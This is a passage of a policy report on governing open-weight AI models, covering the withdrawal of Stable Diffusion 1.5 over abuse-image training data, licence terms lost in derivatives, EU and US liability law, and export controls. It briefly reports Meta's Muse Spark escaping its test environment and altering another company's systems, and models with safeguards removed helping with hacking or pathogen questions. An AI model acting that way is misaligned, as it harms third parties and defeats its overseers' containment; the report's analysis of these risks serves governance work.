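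Evidence of serious abuse appeared within a year. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes a June 2023 report in which Stanford researchers and the child-safety organisation Thorn found that criminals were using freely available image generators to make child sexual abuse material. Some had fine-tuned models on real abuse images to create new pictures of particular victims. That October, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that collects reports of such material, said its analysts had examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a month and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal.

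Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the IWF and a 2025 study by Hawkins and colleagues, among others.

### Removing version 1.5

Thiel's report in December 2023 showed that the data used to train Stable Diffusion included links to abuse images. Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. In August 2024, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still available. Runway removed it days later, on 29 August.

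Harris and other critics saw the withdrawal as a response to their questions. Runway called it a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained. Whatever the real reason, this explanation gave people who already had a copy no reason to stop using it. LAION, by contrast, had told users what was wrong with its dataset and how to clean it.

Hugging Face recorded more than six million downloads of version 1.5 in the month before its removal. At a similar rate, it would have been downloaded about 50 million times in the eight months between Thiel's report and the removal. Even allowing for automated requests, an earlier withdrawal would have prevented many new copies.

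Within nine days of the removal, a volunteer account had put the same model back on Hugging Face. An early copy of Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page shows 3.77 million beside the model, apparently its monthly downloads, and a later copy shows 2.36 million. The first figure is more than a third below the six million recorded on the official page. The withdrawal may have caused some of that fall, but newer image models were also replacing this one, and it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed.

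The model also remained on Civitai, another site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of derivatives. A spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that Civitai did not know what data Runway had used for training and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. In April 2024, Civitai and nine other companies had committed to a set of child-safety principles, which included limiting the distribution of models used to make abuse material.

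The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). That is about 2.8 times the average rate for 2025. These counts cover only still images, and the amount of video is also rising, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

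The IWF's totals depend partly on where its analysts look, so they don't measure how much abuse material exists. The nearly 3,000 criminal images they found on one forum in one month of 2023 equal about two-thirds of the total for 2025. The published figures also don't separate images by the model that made them. They show that this kind of abuse continued after version 1.5 was withdrawn, but not whether the withdrawal reduced it.

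A replacement can help if it is safer and people want to use it. Stability AI says it filtered the training data for later versions. However, removing abuse images from the data may not prevent a model from making new ones. According to Fortune, researchers had thought before Thiel's report that models did this by combining what they learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. LAION's stricter version of its cleaned dataset addresses part of this problem by removing 176 million links, which leaves out most sexual images. Any model trained on the cleaned data would still need its own tests.

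### What a hosting site can find

A site that agrees to remove a model first has to find the copies. Exact re-uploads are the easiest to identify, because identical files have identical fingerprints (hashes). The *Stable Diffusion v1.5* archive that another user posted on Hugging Face, for example, points to a "hash-identical" file. A site could keep the fingerprints of withdrawn files and check new uploads against them. This would miss compressed or fine-tuned versions, which the site would need an ancestry test to identify.

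| Kind of copy | How to find it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact re-upload on the same site | Compare file fingerprints | The site |
| Copy made with the site's own copying tool | Check the site's records | The site, which can remove a whole network at once |
| Compressed or fine-tuned version | Check which parent the uploader named, or compare weights | The site, after deciding whether the fault remains |
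| Copy on another site | Search by name or wait for reports | Only the other site |
| Torrent | Search for public links | Each person sharing the file |
| Copy on a private machine | Usually impossible | The person who has it |

Searching by name is quick, but it can easily miss a model that has been renamed. A search for "WizardLM" would have missed WizardLM-2 under OctoAI's new name, although OctoAI openly explained what the model was. A search can also return results that aren't the model itself, such as discussions of it or programs that work with it.

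IEEE Spectrum's article argues that sites should remove any model known to have been trained on child abuse images and refuse to host it again until someone has rebuilt it without them. It also argues that sites should identify and permanently remove models that people fine-tuned on such images. Removing the fine-tuned models should be less controversial, because they have a criminal purpose. The rule on original training data would also cover derivatives that people use to make landscapes or product pictures. The article argues that even harmless use of such a model victimises the children in the training images again.

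### Who withdrawal stops

The UK AI Security Institute says that ending downloads can still slow a model's spread. It also suggests replacing the withdrawn model with a safer one to make the old version obsolete sooner. How much these measures help depends on who is looking for the model.

Withdrawal mostly affects people who don't much care which version they use. A student who follows a tutorial to a missing page may choose a newer model. Withdrawal also removes the developer's apparent endorsement, and a company choosing a model for a product may avoid one that its developer has withdrawn. But this works only if people see the withdrawal and understand the reason. Anyone who finds WizardLM-2 on the re-uploaded page sees Microsoft's praise for it and no warning.

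A person who wants a particular model can usually find it. When a user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, could not reach Runway's old page, another user gave the address of a copy on the same site. Removing the re-uploads too would have made the search longer, but people could still have turned to Civitai. Someone planning a crime has more reason than most to keep looking, and may already have a copy.

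Withdrawing a model does the most good early, before many people have the files, and when the main hosting sites act together. It does little when an equally dangerous model is freely available, or when criminals have already built their own versions. Even then, a developer may have good reason to stop distributing a model it knows is harmful, because each new download could give somebody a tool they did not have, and developers often lose little by removing an old research model.

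### What researchers and honest users lose

Withdrawing a model can cause trouble for legitimate users. The user who could not reach Runway's page wanted to fine-tune version 1.5 and thought there was a problem with the licence agreement. Software that fetches a model by name can also stop working when the page disappears. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, posted on another model's page, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned users that Runway's version was gone and told them to use a different one.

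These users then have to trust a stranger's upload. Most re-uploads may be genuine, but an attacker could distribute malicious code under a withdrawn model's name. A developer could reduce both problems by leaving a notice at the old address with the reason for the withdrawal, a recommended replacement and the fingerprints of the original files. The fingerprints would let people with a legitimate reason to keep the old version check that their copy is authentic, but they would also help others confirm that they had found the withdrawn model.

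Researchers can't repeat earlier experiments if they can no longer get the same data or model. LAION makes this argument for reissuing its dataset, and points out that many companies do not reveal what they train on. LAION has an interest in defending open datasets, but Thiel's investigation supports the point. He could search LAION-5B for abuse material because it was public, while outsiders can't do the same with a company's private training data.

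Restricted access can preserve some of this research. A developer could remove the public download and still give the files to approved researchers, as LAION does with its cleaned dataset. This would have worked for WizardLM-2, because outside researchers could have run the missing test. It would not work for the original LAION-5B, because researchers who followed its links could have downloaded illegal images. LAION deleted its own copies wherever it suspected such links and gave researchers the cleaned version instead.

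## Who is legally responsible for a freely downloadable system

A developer can't take back downloaded copies, but it may be able to sue people who misuse them. Anyone the system harms may also be able to sue the developer. The developer's rights against users come mainly from its licence, while its duties to everyone else depend on the country. In the European Union, those duties come mainly from three recent laws: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive.

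### What a licence can forbid

Standard open-source licences don't limit what people use a program for. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves such licences, rejects any that exclude a field of activity. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which is one of these, so a person who uses the model for surveillance does not break the licence's terms.

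Some developers write their own licence terms. Meta's Llama licence restricts commercial use above certain numbers of users, bans using Llama to train competing models, and prohibits its use for some purposes and in some places, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Willison notes in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* that Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K2 model requires companies to credit the model in any product with more than 100 million monthly users. Moonshot can enforce that term fairly easily, because a product of that size is hard to hide. A ban on something people do offline is harder to enforce, because the developer first has to find out that they are doing it.

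Usually only the developer can enforce its licence, and its legal grounds for doing so are uncertain. A licence gives people permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid, but copyright protects only works with a human author. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes copyright protection for weights as unlikely, though there is no settled precedent. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms, for example by clicking "accept" on a gated download page. It would not bind someone who got the same file from a torrent without agreeing to them.

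In 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions, built on an early version of Meta's Llama model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese military's main research academy, according to a Reuters story in The Japan Times (2024). According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogues, and Meta responded that its terms forbid military use.

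The story relied on an academic paper, so it doesn't show that the Chinese army used ChatBIT in operations. But the ban did not stop the researchers from building it. *Beyond the Binary* cites the case as evidence that developers often can't enforce their licences. Meta could have tried to sue the institutes, but winning would not have removed the weights from their computers.

### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

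A derivative's page shows the original model's licence terms only if the uploader repeats them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often uploaders do this. They collected 2,142,823 model pages from Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one made from it. They then followed 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. They used a program to detect restrictions in the licence texts. On 200 texts that a person and a language model had also labelled, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those present.

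The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. After h steps, it was roughly

(1/2)^(h/1.31)

On this curve, 59% of direct derivatives still show a restriction. After two steps the share is 35%, and after five it is 7%.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the public record was complete enough to show which terms applied to a model. It was complete enough for only 38% of direct derivatives and 9% of models seven steps from the original. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because fewer than a fifth of the models there pass this check. Gaps in the record at earlier steps probably matter more in practice, since most derivatives are only a few steps from the original.

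The researchers blame the way people reuse models, and compare it with PyPI, a library of Python software in which programs explicitly list the packages they depend on. A score for how restrictive PyPI licences are fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step but levelled off at between 0.30 and 0.42 after three to five. The comparison only partly supports their explanation, because the PyPI score covers rules about sharing code rather than harmful uses, and it also lost almost half its value at the first step.

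In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed licences along 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model, to an application on GitHub. Licences written specifically for AI, which often forbid uses such as surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 dropped the model's restrictions.

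These figures may exaggerate the problem, because an application's licence label may cover only the programmer's own code. The sample also includes only models whose makers named their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Still, a hospital that reads only the application's label would probably not learn that the model inside it has a restriction on medical use.

A missing label does not necessarily cancel the original terms. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Milan court's ruling that a company lost its licence retroactively by breaking the terms, so its sales infringed copyright. They also cite Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated labelled as MIT-licensed without the rights holders' permission. Anthropic, which they name among the companies that trained models on Books3, settled a case over pirated books for $1.5 billion. A company that builds on a downloaded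 model therefore needs to check where the model and its data came from.

### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and another for the general-purpose models inside many of them. It applies to providers who place either on the European market, wherever they are based, so Z.ai, a Chinese company, can have duties under it.

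Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls this exemption surprisingly limited. The exemption does not cover prohibited systems, systems with transparency duties (such as chatbots) or "high-risk" systems, which include many that affect jobs, credit or medical treatment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

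From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban placing on the market any system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that makes such images foreseeably and repeatably "without requiring significant technical modification", if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Open-source systems are not exempt. But when someone gets round a safeguard, the provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the amendments mention open source as an example.

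Under these rules, the provider of a system like Stable Diffusion would have to consider how easily users could switch off its filter. If users only had to change one setting, a regulator could reasonably argue that no significant modification was necessary. This is less clear if they had to fine-tune the model. Because the ban applies to systems, it is also unclear how far it covers a developer that publishes only weights.

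Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare technical documents for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Article 53(2) removes both duties if the weights are public and the licence allows people to use, change and share the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence that limits commercial use by number of users, as Llama's does, probably does not qualify for the exemption.

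These exemptions do not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models whose effects could spread widely. The Act presumes a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and reach. The Act presumes high reach if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

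A hosting company can count registered businesses from its customer accounts, but the publisher of an ungated download often has no such list. The presumption based on that count therefore works poorly for open-weight models, and it could discourage developers from registering users they might later need to warn. The test based on training computation works better because it does not depend on how many copies exist.

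### When someone else becomes the provider

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* explains that anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, can become its provider under Article 25. So can someone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

The original provider then loses that status for the changed system. Under the 2026 amendments, it must still give the new provider technical documents, information about known faults and access for testing, and authorities can fine it if it doesn't. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) also exempts makers of open-source components, other than general-purpose models, from having to sign supply agreements with companies that use those components.

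Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third as much computation as the original training. The derivative that Zhu and colleagues identified, which had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, would pass that threshold. Most fine-tuning uses far less computation. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computation, so the most dangerous derivatives can fall outside the rule.

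### Ordering the recall of copies nobody can find

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, may first discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

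A provider can comply with a withdrawal by taking down its own download page, but a recall is harder. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return or an end to its use. If the Commission applied the same definition to models, a provider might satisfy it by warning known users, asking hosts to stop serving the model and publishing a safer replacement. That reading would be sensible, because a provider cannot delete files from a stranger's computer, whatever the fine. But it would also let a provider complete a legal recall while thousands of copies kept working.

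Article 93 also covers only providers. After Runway took down Stable Diffusion 1.5, a volunteer put it back on Hugging Face. Someone who only re-uploads another company's model would not normally count as its provider, and the Commission would need a different legal basis to approach the hosting site. The Commission has the most influence over companies with customers or assets in Europe, and much less over an anonymous uploader elsewhere.

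The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that developers of open-weight models will struggle to monitor misuse. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

### Security duties and open-source stewards

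The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that can connect to other devices or a network. It requires manufacturers to design them securely and to fix vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

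The Act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes code without making money from it is therefore not a manufacturer, even if they accept donations that only cover their costs. Charging more than cost for technical support could change that. A manufacturer that uses the volunteer's code must check that it is safe to include and report any vulnerability it finds to whoever maintains the code.

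The Act sets lighter duties for open-source stewards, organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation seems to qualify, since it employs people to maintain OpenClaw, and NVIDIA and Microsoft build products on the code. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities can't fine it under the Act for failing to do so. Stewards must be organisations, so Peter Steinberger would not have been one when he published OpenClaw by himself.

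These rules suit agent software better than model weights. The Act defines software as computer code, and it is unclear whether weights, which are a file of numbers, count as software before someone combines them with a program. A company that sells the two together clearly has to keep that product secure.

### Who pays for an injury

The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injuries and some other losses without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, though a court can presume either if the technology makes proof too difficult. National laws based on the directive explicitly cover software and AI systems, and apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

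The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company puts such software in its own product, an injured person can claim against the company but not the volunteer who wrote the code. The exclusion may not protect a business that gives software away to make money in other ways. It is unsettled how courts would treat a company that publishes a model's weights for free but charges for hosted access to it.

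The manufacturer of a commercial product can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. Under the directive, control includes the ability to supply updates. The seller of a downloadable program may therefore be liable for failing to publish a safety update, even though it can't install one itself. The directive's introductory text adds that the seller is not responsible if an owner fails to install an update the seller has supplied.

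Control also covers changes that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Open-source licences expressly allow people to change the model, so an injured person might argue that a commercial developer had authorised a dangerous change. The developer could answer that general permission to modify a model is not approval of every change. The developer's argument seems stronger when someone has deliberately removed safeguards, but no court has settled the point.

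The United States has no comparable federal law. People usually sue under state law, either for carelessness or for a defective product. Defective product claims generally require a business that sells or supplies the product, so a volunteer would mostly face claims for carelessness. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, but that company ran the service itself. For downloaded models, an important question is whether the original developer is still responsible after someone else changes the model. Many states protect manufacturers from liability for substantial changes they could not have foreseen, but developers now know that people remove safeguards. State legislatures were already considering who should be liable for such changes in 2024, according to Partnership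 on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*.

### A volunteer's tool in a hospital

Suppose a volunteer in the EU writes a program that turns recorded conversations into notes, using a downloaded speech model such as Whisper. After 500 people test the program and find no serious faults, the volunteer publishes it under the MIT licence. Hospitals begin using it, and a company later sells its own version.

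| What happens | What the volunteer owes | What the hospital owes | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | Correct licence notices, and reasonable care under national law | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Hospitals use the tool to type notes | Nothing new, unless the volunteer starts to make money from it | Staff training, privacy and proper care of patients | Nothing yet |
| One hospital adapts the tool to rank emergency patients | At most, cooperation with the hospital, which a clear warning in advance can rule out | From December 2027, the duties of a high-risk system's provider | Nothing yet |
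| A company sells the tool under its own name | Nothing new | The same care as before | Security repairs, reports of attacks, and compensation for injuries from defects |

A clean beta test does not change any of these duties. It is evidence that the volunteer took some care, but it can't rule out rare faults. It also gives the company little protection. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Researchers reported in 2024 that Whisper sometimes invents sentences, so the company could hardly use that defence for an error of this kind.

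If the company's version also suggests diagnoses, it will probably count as a medical device. Medical device law would then replace the Cyber Resilience Act for that product. If that law requires an outside body to approve the device, the AI Act's high-risk rules will also apply from August 2028, and the company will be the provider under those rules.

Suppose the tool invents a drug allergy, a doctor relies on the note and a patient is injured. If the hospital bought the company's version, the patient can claim against the company without proving carelessness. The hospital may also be liable if the doctor should have checked the note. If the hospital downloaded the free version, the patient may have no manufacturer to claim against under the directive. The patient would usually have to show that the hospital was at fault, or possibly the volunteer, who probably couldn't afford to pay. Before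 using a free tool, the hospital should ask its insurer whether its policy covers such a claim, and assign someone to watch for fixes, since no supplier has a duty to provide them.

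## What governments can do before and after release

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been hurt, so a government that wants to prevent harm has to act sooner. It can act only on people and companies within its jurisdiction. Before release, the developer controls the weights, so one order can stop publication. Afterwards, officials have to deal with hosting sites, cloud companies, their own agencies and the owners of systems that an attacker might target.

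| When | Measure | Point of control | How people could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Safety review or licensing | The developer | Publish from another country, or train an approved model further |
| Before | Export control on models | Companies that send technology abroad | Publish before the rule takes effect, or pass copies on |
| Before | Export control on chips | Chipmakers and data centres | Smuggle chips, or rent computers abroad |
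| After | Orders to hosting sites | Hugging Face and similar sites | Use a foreign site, a torrent or a renamed copy |
| After | Orders to computing providers | Cloud companies | Use a private machine or a foreign cloud |
| After | Limits on official purchasing | Government agencies and their suppliers | Sell a product without naming the model inside it |
| After | Incident reporting | Companies that develop, host or use models | Say nothing, or run the model privately |
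| After | Stronger defences | Owners of software and networks | Attack those who have not installed the repairs |

### Reviewing models before release

In July 2024 the US government considered restricting open weights and decided against it for the time being. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, recommended that officials monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. It warned that other countries could use open models for military planning, or learn enough from them to weaken American controls on chip exports.

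NTIA's examples included Meta's Llama 2. Two years later, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). The US government's testing centre, CAISI, published five reports on such models between January 2025 and August 2026. CNAS, a Washington research group, reports in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) that one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking or online fraud, while comparable American models almost always refused.

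In 2026 the Trump administration also started a voluntary safety review of advanced models and has revealed little about it. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaign that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from review.

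During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1 of Meta's Muse Spark, a hosted model, reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. As MacCarthy argues, it would make no sense to test the new version less thoroughly just because anyone could download it.

Reviewers of an open-weight model can remove its refusals themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge what the model can then do. This is the better answer to a common objection, that reviewing such a model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also fine-tune hosted models to weaken their safeguards, but the comparison is weak because a host can close the account of a customer who does so. He cites a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards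 removed how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. Reviewers would also have to establish whether such an answer was correct and whether it added anything to what a novice could easily find.

Reviewers will make mistakes. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that an open model could pass a badly designed test and then spread worldwide. Officials who wrongly refuse a release can allow it a few months later, but they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. An approval also covers only the reviewed model, not the versions that other people make from it.

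Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards for all developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

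For open weights, it matters most when governments use these powers. If a government refused a release under a system like the MONITOR Act's, the developer could still keep the weights private. An order to block a published model would stop only its official distribution. Evaluators inside a company could spot a danger before release, but American officials can't place them inside Z.ai or Moonshot in China.

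### Controlling exports of models and chips

An export control requires a company to get a licence before sending something abroad. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences for exporting the weights of advanced closed models to any country. The rule did not cover published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights.

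The government has used export law against hosted models, as in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can also reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right "chokepoints". The developer cannot disable a model once its file is published, so the useful chokepoints are the moment before publication and the computers needed to train or run the model.

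During 2026, US officials suggested several ways to restrict Chinese models. An article on Just Security, a website on law and national security, lists a ban on using them in government systems, a declaration of national emergency to limit commercial transactions, warning letters, disclosure rules and hostile congressional hearings. Officials also suggested using export controls to limit what American companies could obtain from abroad, which the article calls puzzling because those would be imports. These measures would mostly affect companies that want to obey the law.

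CNAS prefers to act earlier, by making it harder for Chinese companies to build advanced models. It says these companies smuggle American-designed chips, rent foreign data centres to avoid export controls and train their models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access.

A July commentary in Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale" because China narrowed the gap during three years of tighter restrictions. It reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61% among the top models in 2026. But a narrower gap doesn't prove the controls failed, since China might have caught up faster without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind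 as a result. If he is right, the controls may be slowing Chinese developers without stopping them from publishing very capable models.

### China's move towards tiered control

Cheung and Wang give several reasons why China supports open weights. Developers around the world improve the models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to run the models, and the government and army can use them offline without depending on a foreign company. Openness also helps Chinese companies win customers. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Zhipu had to be open to enter their market. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, adds that wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users.

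Some Chinese scholars want limits on the open release of AI. In May 2026, at a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities, more advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive technology would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Like *Beyond the Binary*, these proposals make openness depend on a model's risks.

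In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. According to CNAS, the options included barring public release. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published draft rules in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), proposing to add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports and inviting comments until 15 November.

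The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Other technologies, such as AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, would go on a restricted list. A ministry spokesperson explained how the rules would apply to open release and restricted models, as reported by Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

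| How a company offers the technology abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence, normally granted as soon as the company applies |
| Has already made it public | No control |
| Offers it through an API, an app or a website | No control |
| Supplies a lightweight version for users' own devices | No control |
| Installs the model locally abroad | Licence needed |
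| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |

The draft is far from a ban on open weights. GLM-5.3 had been public for seven weeks when it came out, so the exemption for public technology appears to cover that model. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS nevertheless saw a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. He has a point, because once companies need a licence to publish, even one granted automatically, officials can later make it harder to get.

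Whether a developer can publish a general-purpose model that can both find flaws and write attacks depends largely on how officials classify it. The developer could expect a quick licence if they treat it as a tool for finding flaws, but publication would presumably be illegal if they treat it as a generator of malicious code. The ministry says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds, according to iFeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It also plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. A model too advanced to publish one year could therefore become legal to publish the next, in which case the control would only delay its publication.

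Companies must now register before exporting any of the proposed technologies, and name the recipient, the destination and the expected price. This requirement took effect immediately and applies until the final list comes into force. These rules suit a contract with one foreign customer, but a free public download has no single recipient or destination, and no price.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that fear of political dissent will lead Beijing to stop open releases, because the state already monitors the platforms that dissidents would need. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-designed biological weapons seems more likely to change its policy. Even then, officials could require safer training data instead of closing the models. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies would probably meet new dangers first because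 they are ahead, which would give China time to react. That reasoning is weaker if open release itself creates the danger, because hosted American models would not reveal it.

### What a lag of several months gives defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

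AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used only a few simulated networks. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

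The estimate predates GLM-5.3 and was not a forecast. AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would match the large advances Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 put it ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder, and found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Defenders with access to the best closed models can use the interval to find and repair flaws before criminals can download a model of similar ability. Suppose that finding a flaw and preparing a repair takes 90 days, and that half of the remaining vulnerable machines then get the repair every 100 days. If the open model arrives L days after the closed one, with L at least 90, the share of machines still vulnerable is

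(1/2)^((L − 90)/100)

| Lag between closed and open models | Machines still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 10 months (300 days) | 23% |
| 7 months (210 days) | 44% |
| 4 months (120 days) | 81% |

In this example, shortening the lag from seven months to four nearly doubles the number of vulnerable machines, because preparing the repair takes most of the shorter lag. If defenders could prepare the repair in 30 days, a four-month lag would leave 54% of machines vulnerable instead of 81%.

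The interval is shorter for anyone who gets the closed model late. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a volunteer who maintained a small program may not have been able to use it. AISI tested only cyber abilities, and a few months' warning would be less useful against a biological threat, which a software update cannot fix.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to use such large models at a dangerous scale. But AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's models. At those prices, a criminal could rent computers for many such attempts.

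### Acting after release

MacCarthy proposes enforcing a ban on dangerous models through Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most businesses use these services and would probably give up a banned model. Criminals could avoid the services, though MacCarthy claims they would have to use them too. People shared Meta's first LLaMA model by torrent, and a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 fits on one machine with eight graphics chips. A cloud company also can't always tell which model a customer is running on a rented computer. Inspecting customers' files would reveal more, but it would take away the privacy that leads hospitals and law firms to run their own models.

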